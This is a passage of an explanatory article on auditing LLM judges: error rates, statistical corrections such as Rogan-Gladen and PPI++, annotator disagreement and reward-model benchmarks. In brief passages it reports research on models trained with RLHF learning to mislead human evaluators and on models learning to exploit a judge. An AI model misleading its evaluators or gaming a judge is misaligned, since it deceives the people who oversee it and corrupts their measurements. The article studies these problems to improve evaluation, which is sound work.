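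Each figure also needs a confidence interval, a range showing how much it might vary from sample to sample. The sensitivity of 80% was measured on 100 unsafe answers, which gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. If the developer had labelled only 100 answers, about 10 would have been unsafe. Catching 8 of those 10 would also give a sensitivity of 80%, but with an interval of 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be of much use.

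### Correcting the judge's count

The judge flags 12.5% of answers, although only 10% are unsafe, because its 45 false alarms outnumber the 20 unsafe answers it misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates the true rate when it is low and understates it when it is high. For this judge, the change happens at 20%. If half of all answers were unsafe, it would flag only 42.5%.

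Lee's team recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that a judge's flags are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms. If $p$ is the share of answers the judge flags, the true share is

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

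For the judge above, this is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%.

Now suppose the developer improves the chatbot until only 1% of its answers are unsafe, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge flags 80% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the safe ones, or 5.75% of all answers.

| | 10% of answers unsafe | 1% of answers unsafe |
|---|---|---|
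| Share the judge flags | 12.5% | 5.75% |
| Precision | 64% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.675 | 0.22 |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 1% |

Unsafe answers are now a tenth as common, but the number of answers the judge flags has only about halved, and six out of seven flags are false alarms. Kappa has dropped sharply even though the judge's error rates on safe and unsafe answers haven't changed, so we can't compare kappas from two datasets without knowing how common bad answers were in each. Sensitivity and specificity are better suited to such comparisons.

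The corrected rate is right in both columns, but in the second, a small error in the judge's assumed error rates can change it substantially. If the judge's specificity on the new answers were 94% instead of 95%, the judge would flag 6.7% of them, and the correction, still using the old specificity, would give an unsafe rate of 2.3%, more than twice the true figure. Even if neither error rate changes, the developer only has estimates of them from 1,000 labelled answers. Because of this, even with an unlimited number of new verdicts, the interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a range from 0 to about 2.8%. The developer could conclude that the chatbot has improved, but not that its unsafe rate has fallen to 1%.

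If only 1% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 unsafe ones. A developer can save effort by labelling 500 flagged and 500 unflagged answers and weighting the results to match the full set. In a set of 100,000, the judge would flag 5,750 answers and pass 94,250, including 200 unsafe ones. The 500 unflagged answers would then contain about one unsafe answer on average. The estimated sensitivity would be about 81% if the annotators found one, 68% if they found two, and 100% if they found none. A developer who needs to show high sensitivity to rare failures should therefore expect to label thousands of unflagged answers.

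### How many human labels a judge can save

If people have to label answers anyway, the developer could skip the judge and estimate the unsafe rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for a fixed number of labels. Their formula implies that when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% before a Rogan-Gladen estimate can be more precise than the labels alone. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None met the formula's condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

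Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels more efficiently. It starts from the rate that people found and adjusts it if the labelled sample looks unusual to the judge. A refined version, PPI++, scales the adjustment. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it as

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the rate according to the human labels, the two $\hat p$ terms are the shares of new and labelled answers that the judge flags, and $\lambda$ is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The original form of PPI sets $\lambda$ to 1.

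Suppose the judge flags 12.5% of the 1,000 labelled answers but only 11.5% of 100,000 further answers from the same chatbot. The labelled sample probably contained slightly too many unsafe answers by chance. The best $\lambda$ for this judge is about 0.62, so PPI++ lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.4%. If the judge were useless, the best $\lambda$ would be 0 and the estimate would use the human labels alone.

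With 1,000 human labels, an unsafe rate of 10% and plenty of further verdicts, the approximate margins of error are:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±2.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 points |

So this judge makes the Rogan-Gladen estimate slightly worse than the labels alone, whereas PPI++ matches the precision of about 1,860 labels.

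However, PPI assumes that the labelled and new answers come from the same source. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the true rate changes between them. When the chatbot improves to 1% unsafe and the judge flags 5.75%, original PPI with the old labels gives 10 + (5.75 − 12.5) = 3.25%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 1%, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. PPI++ is generally better for a developer who can label a fresh sample for each new version. Rogan-Gladen is better for one who has to reuse old labels, but they have to assume that the error rates are still the same.

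The savings also have a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The health chatbot gives safe answers 90% of the time, so the limit applies to judges that are right 90% of the time. One such judge calls every answer safe and saves no labels. The most useful one catches all 100 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 100 safe ones, which reduces the number of labels PPI++ needs by 44%. The limit matters most for the newest and strongest systems, since there may be no judge more accurate than they are.

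### Comparing two systems

A judge's mistakes can matter more when developers use it to compare two chatbots. The judge may be good at spotting one chatbot's errors and poor at spotting the other's, which can make the worse chatbot score higher. If it made mistakes at the same rate on both, they would shrink the measured difference but wouldn't reverse it.

Fiedler tested this with two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality with Youden's J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a judge that guesses, 1 for a perfect one, and 0.75 for the safety judge above. Mistral Large, used as the judge, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

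| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. Correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake much larger, because the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ put the right model ahead but tripled its lead. In mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, J was higher and didn't clearly differ between them, but shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points. A developer comparing two systems therefore needs labelled answers from both.

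Because of these failures, Fiedler recommends that a report state whether its figures are raw or corrected, how many labelled answers the correction used, and whether those answers came from every system compared. The report should also give sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and for a comparison, the difference in J between the systems. If J is low or differs a lot between systems, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of searching for the correction that gives the most favourable result. That seems right, because none of the methods handled the biology questions well.

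### Whether a judge can replace an annotator

People make errors too, so a developer may want to know whether a judge would do at least as well as another annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 answers. The test sets one person aside and checks, for each answer, whether the judge or that person agrees with more of the remaining annotators. Because a judge is cheaper, the test allows it to fall short by a margin. The paper uses 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts, 15 when they are skilled and 10 when they are crowd workers. The judge counts as beating the annotator if its shortfall is significantly smaller than the margin. The test repeats this for every annotator, adjusting for multiple comparisons, and the judge passes if it beats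 at least half of them.

Suppose that, over 100 answers, the annotator does better on 17, the judge does better on 12, and they tie on 71, so the judge falls short by 5 points. The judge passes the test easily with a margin of 20 points (the test statistic is −2.8) but fails with a margin of 10 (−0.9). The choice of margin can therefore decide the result, and a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the person it replaces.

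The margin is a serious problem when bad answers are rare. A judge that calls everything safe can do worse than an annotator only on answers that the annotator calls unsafe. If those make up 10% of the sample, the judge can trail by at most 10 points, so with enough answers this worthless judge will pass at a margin of 20 points. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for imbalanced labels, which is the right one for testing a safety judge.

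They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where the task was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations. On SummEval, a set of ratings of news summaries, most models passed for relevance but failed for consistency, which concerns whether a summary's claims match the article.

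The original test doesn't work when different people label different answers, as they usually do in large projects. Omar's team, which includes all three creators of the original test, published a replacement in November 2026. It repeatedly draws a random sample of answers with three human labels each and computes Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one human label per answer with the judge's and recomputes alpha. The judge passes if the swap increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions.

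Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, a judge is much less likely to pass this version of the test by always giving the most common label. If three annotators are each right 95% of the time and 10% of answers are unsafe, their alpha is about 0.61. Replacing one of them with a judge that calls everything safe lowers it to 0.26, far below the minimum needed to pass.

Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models, most of them much newer, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. This rose to 47% when each judge used its best prompt, but that gives a judge several chances to pass, so 35% is the safer guide. On DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, swapping in the judge's label lowered alpha for ten of the eleven models.

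The team could check the test on one image dataset with known correct labels. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works when the annotators are mostly right, since their average accuracy here was 94%. The test can't detect a mistake that the judge and the annotators share. Omar and colleagues also advise against using it when human alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations even random labels began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1.

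### What researchers do in practice

Google published similar advice on auditing judges in October 2026, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). It recommends repeating each judgement to see whether the verdict changes, and measuring agreement with human experts with a statistic that corrects for chance, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test answers are good. It also recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and comparing verdicts from at least two models. Three research papers from 2026 show how far common practice follows this advice.

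Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to judge answers to engineering and cooking questions. They had three volunteers per subject compare 60 pairs of responses, in random order and with written guidelines. The judge agreed with individual annotators 62–80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. The researchers conclude that the judge agrees with people about as much as people agree with each other.

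The kappas make this result less reassuring. They ranged from 0.22 to 0.55 between the judge and annotators, and averaged 0.25 and 0.30 between annotators, so the judge met a low human standard. Raw agreement could also mislead. On cooking, the judge agreed with one annotator on 80% of pairs and with another on 75%, but the kappas were 0.30 and 0.48 respectively, because the judge and the first annotator would have agreed more often by chance. Each figure is based on at most 60 pairs, so the margins of error are around 10 points or more. The human check covered only helpfulness, although the paper also reports results on summaries and safety.

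*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to recall facts, using verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B as both the training reward and the final measure of success. It compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 200 answers, half from before training and half from after. The judge rejected all 80 answers that people rejected, along with 16 of the 120 that people accepted. The judge and the human labels agreed on 92% of answers, and these counts give a kappa of 0.84.

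The researchers treat the absence of wrongly accepted answers as evidence that the models hadn't learned to exploit the judge. This is decent evidence, but people rejected only 36 of the answers from after training, and finding no wrong acceptances among 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The judge's wrong rejections could matter too, since it rejected 11 good answers from before training but only 5 from after. So accuracy in the sample rose by 14 points according to the judge (from 45% to 59%) but by 8 according to the human labels (from 56% to 64%). The sample is small, so this discrepancy could be chance, but it is the kind of error that Fiedler warns about, and the researchers could have used their own labels to correct for it.

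In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied whether training a model to have a good character protects it from later training that rewards bad behaviour. They used language models to judge the results. To check four of the main measures, they had a model from another family judge 250 to 300 samples for each. Kappa between the two models was 0.88 for harmfulness and 0.88 to 0.99 for the other three. The section on judge agreement reports no comparison with human labels.

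The researchers' comparisons came out the same with the second set of judges, which shows that the results don't depend on one model's quirks. But this check can't establish that the verdicts are right. In the example of the 1,000 health answers, a second judge might catch the same 80 unsafe answers, miss the same 20, and raise 45 false alarms, 32 of them on the same answers as the first judge. The two judges would disagree on only 26 answers, and the kappa between them would be 0.88, but each would still have a kappa of 0.675 with people.

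Shared errors like these are plausible because language models learn from similar text and developers often give them the same instructions. Two judges whose instructions omit careless medical advice could both pass the aspirin answer every time. Disagreement is more informative, because when two models give opposite verdicts on a question with a right answer, at least one must be wrong. Comparing models, as Google suggests, is therefore an inexpensive way to find some errors. When the models agree, a developer still needs human labels or another independent source of truth to know whether they are right.

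## How far human annotators can serve as the reference

Human labels are a good reference for checking trivia answers against an answer key, because annotators nearly always agree. They are a weaker reference for preferences and safety, where careful people often give different labels, and they can fail for truthfulness when a false answer is persuasive enough to fool most annotators.

### How often annotators agree

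Two people choosing the better of two chatbot answers typically agree between 60% and 80% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* cites agreement rates of 63% for MT-Bench and 66% for AlpacaFarm. Agreement was close to 80% on 300 samples from *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data.

How often human annotators agree depends on how different the answers are. For SAGE, the test suite that *Are We on the Right Way* introduces, graduate students compared pairs of answers to 50 questions, and different students saw each pair in opposite orders. Their verdicts matched on 85.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very unequal ability, but on 66.8% when one model had written all the answers.

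Agreement between annotators looks lower when corrected for chance. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa, which penalises opposite verdicts more than near misses, of 0.268 for the dataset MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. It classes about 39% of MultiPref's pairs as having diverging preferences. Published datasets may omit such pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) leaves out tasks where the preferred answer couldn't be estimated confidently. That is sensible for training, but a judge tested only on the remaining pairs will probably look better than it would on ordinary questions.

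The most detailed figures on safety come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), for which 104 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A rating counted as unsafe if the person answered yes to any of 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

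Safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse was true in 4%. A judge that matched the experts perfectly would therefore agree with the crowd on 66% of the conversations, and a developer using the crowd as the reference would conclude that the judge was too strict.

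Human annotators can agree almost completely on truthfulness. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), three people checked 1,200 trivia answers against reference answers, and on average each person matched the majority on 98.5%. Longer answers without a reference are harder to judge. Three annotators judged the correctness of such answers for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images as well as text, and were unanimous on 75%. For yes-or-no judgments, that means two annotators agree about 83% of the time on average.

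### The highest agreement a judge can reach

Disagreement among annotators limits how often a judge can agree with them, but this limit can be higher than the rate at which they agree with each other. Suppose 78% of annotators would prefer the first answer in every pair. Two random annotators would then agree about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), which is the rate AlpacaFarm reports. A judge could agree with a random annotator at most 78% of the time, by always picking the more popular answer.

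If annotators are unanimous on 32% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them still agree 66% of the time, but the best possible judge also agrees with an annotator only 66% of the time. With two labels and 66% agreement between annotators, the ceiling is therefore between 66% and 78%, depending on how the disagreement is spread.

This is how a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other. It may side with the majority more reliably than one person does. In *TaP*, agreement between people and models reached 90.33% in the best case. A judge can also score higher if the reference is a majority vote. In the 78% example, a majority of three annotators picks the more popular answer about 88% of the time, so a judge could score 88%. That figure isn't comparable with the 66% agreement between individuals.

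Ties also complicate comparisons with human annotators. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report 85% raw agreement but a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa probably includes them and counts a judge that picks a winner as disagreeing. The same judges can do much better on other labels. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.489 on MT-Bench and 0.875 on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. Much of the shortfall on MT-Bench therefore seems to come from the labels.

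### A test on which people agree

Thakur and colleagues chose trivia so that a judge's errors couldn't be attributed to disagreement among humans. They tested thirteen judges, eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules, on nine models' answers to 400 questions. The best judge, Llama 3 70B, scored 0.88 on Scott's π, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, compared with 0.96 for people.

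That gap of 0.08 is probably an overestimate, because Thakur's team compared each person with a majority that included the person's own vote, but compared the judges with a single annotator. When three people choose between two labels, every split has one dissenter, so 98.5% agreement with the majority means that about 4.4% of answers were split and that two people agreed on about 97% of answers on average. The same adjustment lowers the human π to about 0.92, which is still higher than the best judge's.

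Judges differed from people more than percent agreement suggests. Based on the human figures, about 61% of labels would match by chance. Llama 3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time, but its π was only 0.59. Some judges with more than 90% agreement gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one. Even GPT-4 Turbo, a strong judge, caught only 33.9% of incomplete answers, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" instead of "Edward VI", though it caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing.

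Whether a judge reaches "human level" depends partly on how closely the humans in the test agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 27 agreed with annotators at least about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. One of the 27 was Llama 3 70B, an older model that had fallen short in the earlier trivia test. In the later test, its kappa was 0.811, while the human average was 0.801.

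Percent agreement can mislead when few items are faulty. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used a panel of language models to find faulty items in BLiMP, a set of paired sentences for testing grammar. The panel's agreement was 94.9%, but it caught only 11% of the faulty pairs. Since 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, a panel that never flagged anything would have scored 94.5%.

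### Why annotators disagree

Suppose three raters call the aspirin answer safe. One overlooked the child's age, which is an error. Another knows about Reye's syndrome but considers such a rare risk acceptable, which is a difference of values. The third took "unsafe" to mean helping someone commit a crime, because the guidelines never defined the word. All three gave the same label, so a developer can't tell from the labels what went wrong.

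When annotators disagree because of careless mistakes, adding more raters helps, since such mistakes tend to cancel out. If the question is vague, it is better to rewrite the guidelines. Neither remedy settles a difference of values, so the developer has to decide whose view should count or report the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement in most datasets comes from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Vague instructions can matter just as much. When *Multimodal RewardBench* improved its instructions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between any two annotators fell by roughly a third, from about 26% to 17%.

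Disagreement caused by raters' differing values is harder to isolate. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divide the agreement within a demographic group by the agreement between its members and everyone else. If raters disagree only through carelessness, the ratio should be about 1. To see whether a higher ratio could be due to chance, they shuffle the raters' demographic details many times and recompute it. They report systematic differences between groups in the DICES ratings. They also cite earlier work that found little difference in safety ratings by race or gender alone but found differences between groups defined by both, which a developer who checked only one characteristic at a time could miss. A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out differences of values, since people in the same demographic group can hold different views.

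Unexplained disagreement can also damage a judge trained on the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, models trained on a mix of opposite preferences learned superficial cues such as text format. Stating beforehand what each preference was based on helped to avoid this.

### When more than one label is reasonable

A single rater may also find two labels defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks still force the rater to choose one label, so a person and a model judge may choose different labels even when they see the answer the same way.

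Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are borderline, and everyone agrees about the other 900. On the borderline answers, people and two judges respond like this:

| | Label when forced to choose | Labels they consider reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| People | Safe | Safe or unsafe |
| Judge A | Unsafe | Safe or unsafe |
| Judge B | Safe | Safe only |

When raters must choose one label, judge B agrees with them on all 1,000 answers and judge A on only 900. But a developer who wants to block anything that could reasonably count as unsafe should choose judge A, because it recognises the same borderline answers as people do, while judge B would let all 100 of them through. Collecting more forced labels wouldn't help, because Guerdan and colleagues prove that the rate at which raters would have accepted both options can't be determined from such labels.

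The researchers tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The judge that looked best when annotators had to choose a single label performed up to 31% worse than the one the researchers' method selected. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second from last with these forced labels. When the researchers allowed for multiple reasonable labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude matched people's decisions to allow or block a text 30% less well.

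The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers had only forced-choice labels from people. They had to assume how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of values based on the judges' behaviour. In one fluency task, the estimated chance that a judge that chose the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

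The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Otherwise, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. If a developer already has labels from raters who had to choose only one, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit.

### When most annotators are wrong

Annotators can also agree on a falsehood. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested whether an assertive tone affects how people judge answers. Some participants marked errors and others rated assertiveness or overall quality, so that one kind of rating wouldn't influence another. Participants were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers.

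Training a model on human preferences can make its errors harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a short time, typically three to ten minutes, to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The time limit probably made people easier to fool, but many annotators also work quickly.

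Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of accepting a persuasive false answer, a majority of three accepts it about 65% of the time, and a larger panel does so even more often. The vote would be a poor reference for truthfulness, because a model that correctly rejected the answer would be scored as wrong. Wen's team could detect the problem only because they had correct answers to compare with.

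More recent work suggests giving annotators help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models labelled answers under human guidance, with relevant examples retrieved for each case. These labels had higher agreement than labels from people or models alone. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the method still works when training has made a chatbot more persuasive.

### Checking consistency without human labels

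SAGE tests judges without human labels. A judge compares six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. It also measures the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's choices to form a consistent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict must be wrong.

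Across thirteen judges, both measures tracked error rates on labelled benchmarks closely, with rank correlations of about 0.8 for LLMBar and 0.88 to 0.89 for RewardBench 2. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave contradictory verdicts on 7.2% of pairs when the answers came from different models and 25% when they came from the same one. On the harder set, about 4.1 of its 30 verdicts per question would have to change to give a consistent ranking. If the correct verdicts form a consistent ranking, at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong.

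But consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a judge can be consistently wrong, like the essay marker that measured only length. A judge that called every pair a tie, or reversed every verdict of a perfect judge, would be perfectly consistent on both measures. The high correlations probably arise because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so they may not hold for a judge trained specifically to be consistent. Even among the thirteen models, Qwen3 4B was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on both sets of answers, though such a small model is unlikely to be the better judge.

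*Are We on the Right Way* also argues that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard, because its student annotators were inconsistent on 33.2% of the harder pairs. But different students saw the two orders of each pair, so this figure measures disagreement between people. Comparing it with Gemini's 25%, which measures how often one model contradicts itself, therefore doesn't show that Gemini is more consistent than an individual person.

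A full run of SAGE costs less than $7, which makes it a cheap way to reject bad judges before paying for human labels.

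## Benchmarks of labelled answers: scores for truthfulness, safety and relevance

A benchmark of labelled answers can show that a judge is consistently wrong, because the benchmark's builders have already marked which answers are good. On the best-known benchmarks, judges usually do better on safety and relevance than on truthfulness. But a judge can get a high safety score just by favouring refusals, and some of the truthfulness labels come from other language models.

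### Choosing one answer from four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six groups. Three of the groups correspond to truthfulness, safety and relevance: Factuality (475 prompts), Safety (450) and Focus (495), which tests whether an answer stays on the subject. About 70% of all the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against twenty widely used chatbot tests and found no overlap, so a judge model is less likely to have been trained on them.

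In these three groups, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones. A reward model scores the four answers separately and gets the item right if the good answer scores highest. Malik's team tested general-purpose models both by having them pick the best of the four and by having them rate each answer alone, and reported whichever method worked better. A judge choosing at random would be right 25% of the time.

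The extra bad answers make the scores look low beside those from tests with pairs. Suppose a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to four answers, and the good answer's score is higher than each bad one's by the same amount $\Delta$. Then

$$P(\text{right, four answers}) = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+3} \qquad P(\text{right, two answers}) = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+1}$$

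A judge that scores 75% when choosing among four answers has $e^{\Delta} = 9$, so it would score 90% when choosing between two. The conversion is rough because a judge is more likely to pick some bad answers than others.

The results from 2025 show that the best judge depends on the quality being tested:

| Judge | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Average of all six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 77.2 |
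| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 78.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (reward model) | 68.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 72.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average but was the worst of these five on factuality. GPT-4.1 was the best on factuality and the worst on the other two. With 475 prompts, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so GPT-4.1's lead over Claude Opus 4 could be chance, but its 17-point lead over Gemini is far too large to be. A developer who wants to catch false answers should therefore look at the Factuality column rather than the average.

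Training data explains some of these differences. Malik's team trained reward models from the same starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two collections of preference pairs:

| Training data | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| Skywork | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Both | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

Combining the collections kept most of the strengths of each.

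Small judges have since caught up with the leaders of 2025. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) lists an average of 78.2 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, higher than any judge in the table above. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports an average of 79.4 for a reward model built on Gemma 2 27B. Both are modest open models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

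### Where the truthfulness labels come from

To build the Factuality set, Malik's team collected ordinary answers from nine models, plus answers from models instructed to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the team made each item from one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate of the four. They dropped the item if Claude picked an answer that GPT-4o had labelled inaccurate, which removed around 30% of the items.

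A judge's Factuality score therefore partly measures agreement with these two models. If both accepted the claim that aspirin definitely causes Reye's syndrome, for example, the benchmark could label an overconfident answer as the accurate one and penalise a judge that correctly rejected it. The filter may also remove some of the hardest questions.

The labels also seem to depend on how the team asked for them. GPT-4o supplied the labels, but it scored only 56.8 on Factuality when Malik's team later tested it as a judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3, although it had picked the labelled answer in every item that survived the filter. When given the benchmark's own prompts, each model failed to reproduce its earlier verdicts on more than a quarter of the items.

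This makes the effect of the training data harder to interpret. The Tulu collection consists of about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled, so a reward model trained on it learns GPT-4o's preferences. Some of that model's 13-point advantage over the Skywork model on Factuality may come from matching GPT-4o's labels, whether or not they are correct.

Some specialist fields have lacked human-checked labels. According to *LegalRewardBench* (2026), language models produced all the labels in an earlier benchmark of legal answers, and the field still had no human-verified benchmark.

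For the factual items in *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with an inserted error, and human annotators confirmed that the first was correct and the second was wrong. In one pair about Schrödinger's cat, the only difference is that the wrong answer has "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer at 4.48 and the wrong one at 4.47. Even with human-checked labels, truthfulness was harder to judge than safety. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score in 2024, ranked 69.5% of the factual pairs and 95.7% of the safety pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

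### Questions with known answers

Benchmarks can also avoid relying on a model's opinion by using questions that have an answer key. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* from college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and coding problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one, producing 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't do well merely by recognising the stronger model's answer.

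Tan's team showed each pair of answers to a judge twice, in opposite orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as errors. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order doesn't affect its scores.

| Judge | Knowledge questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B (fine-tuned judge) | 23.4% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 59.7% | 64.3% |
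| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5% | 80.9% |

Tan and colleagues compare all of these with a chance level of 50%, and conclude that most fine-tuned judges do worse than guessing. That baseline is right for reward models but too high for the others, because a judge that guessed at random would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. One that always picked the first answer would score zero. JudgeLM-7B's 25.1% is about what random guessing would produce, so it is useless on these questions, but there is no sign that it prefers wrong answers. The scoring rule also gives reward models an advantage, so consistency may explain part of their lead over GPT-4o.

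Reasoning before the verdict improved accuracy. With low reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 70.6%, and with high effort it scored more than ten points higher. The improvement was uneven. At high effort, it judged every coding pair correctly but still missed about a third of the knowledge pairs, which are the closest to ordinary questions of fact.

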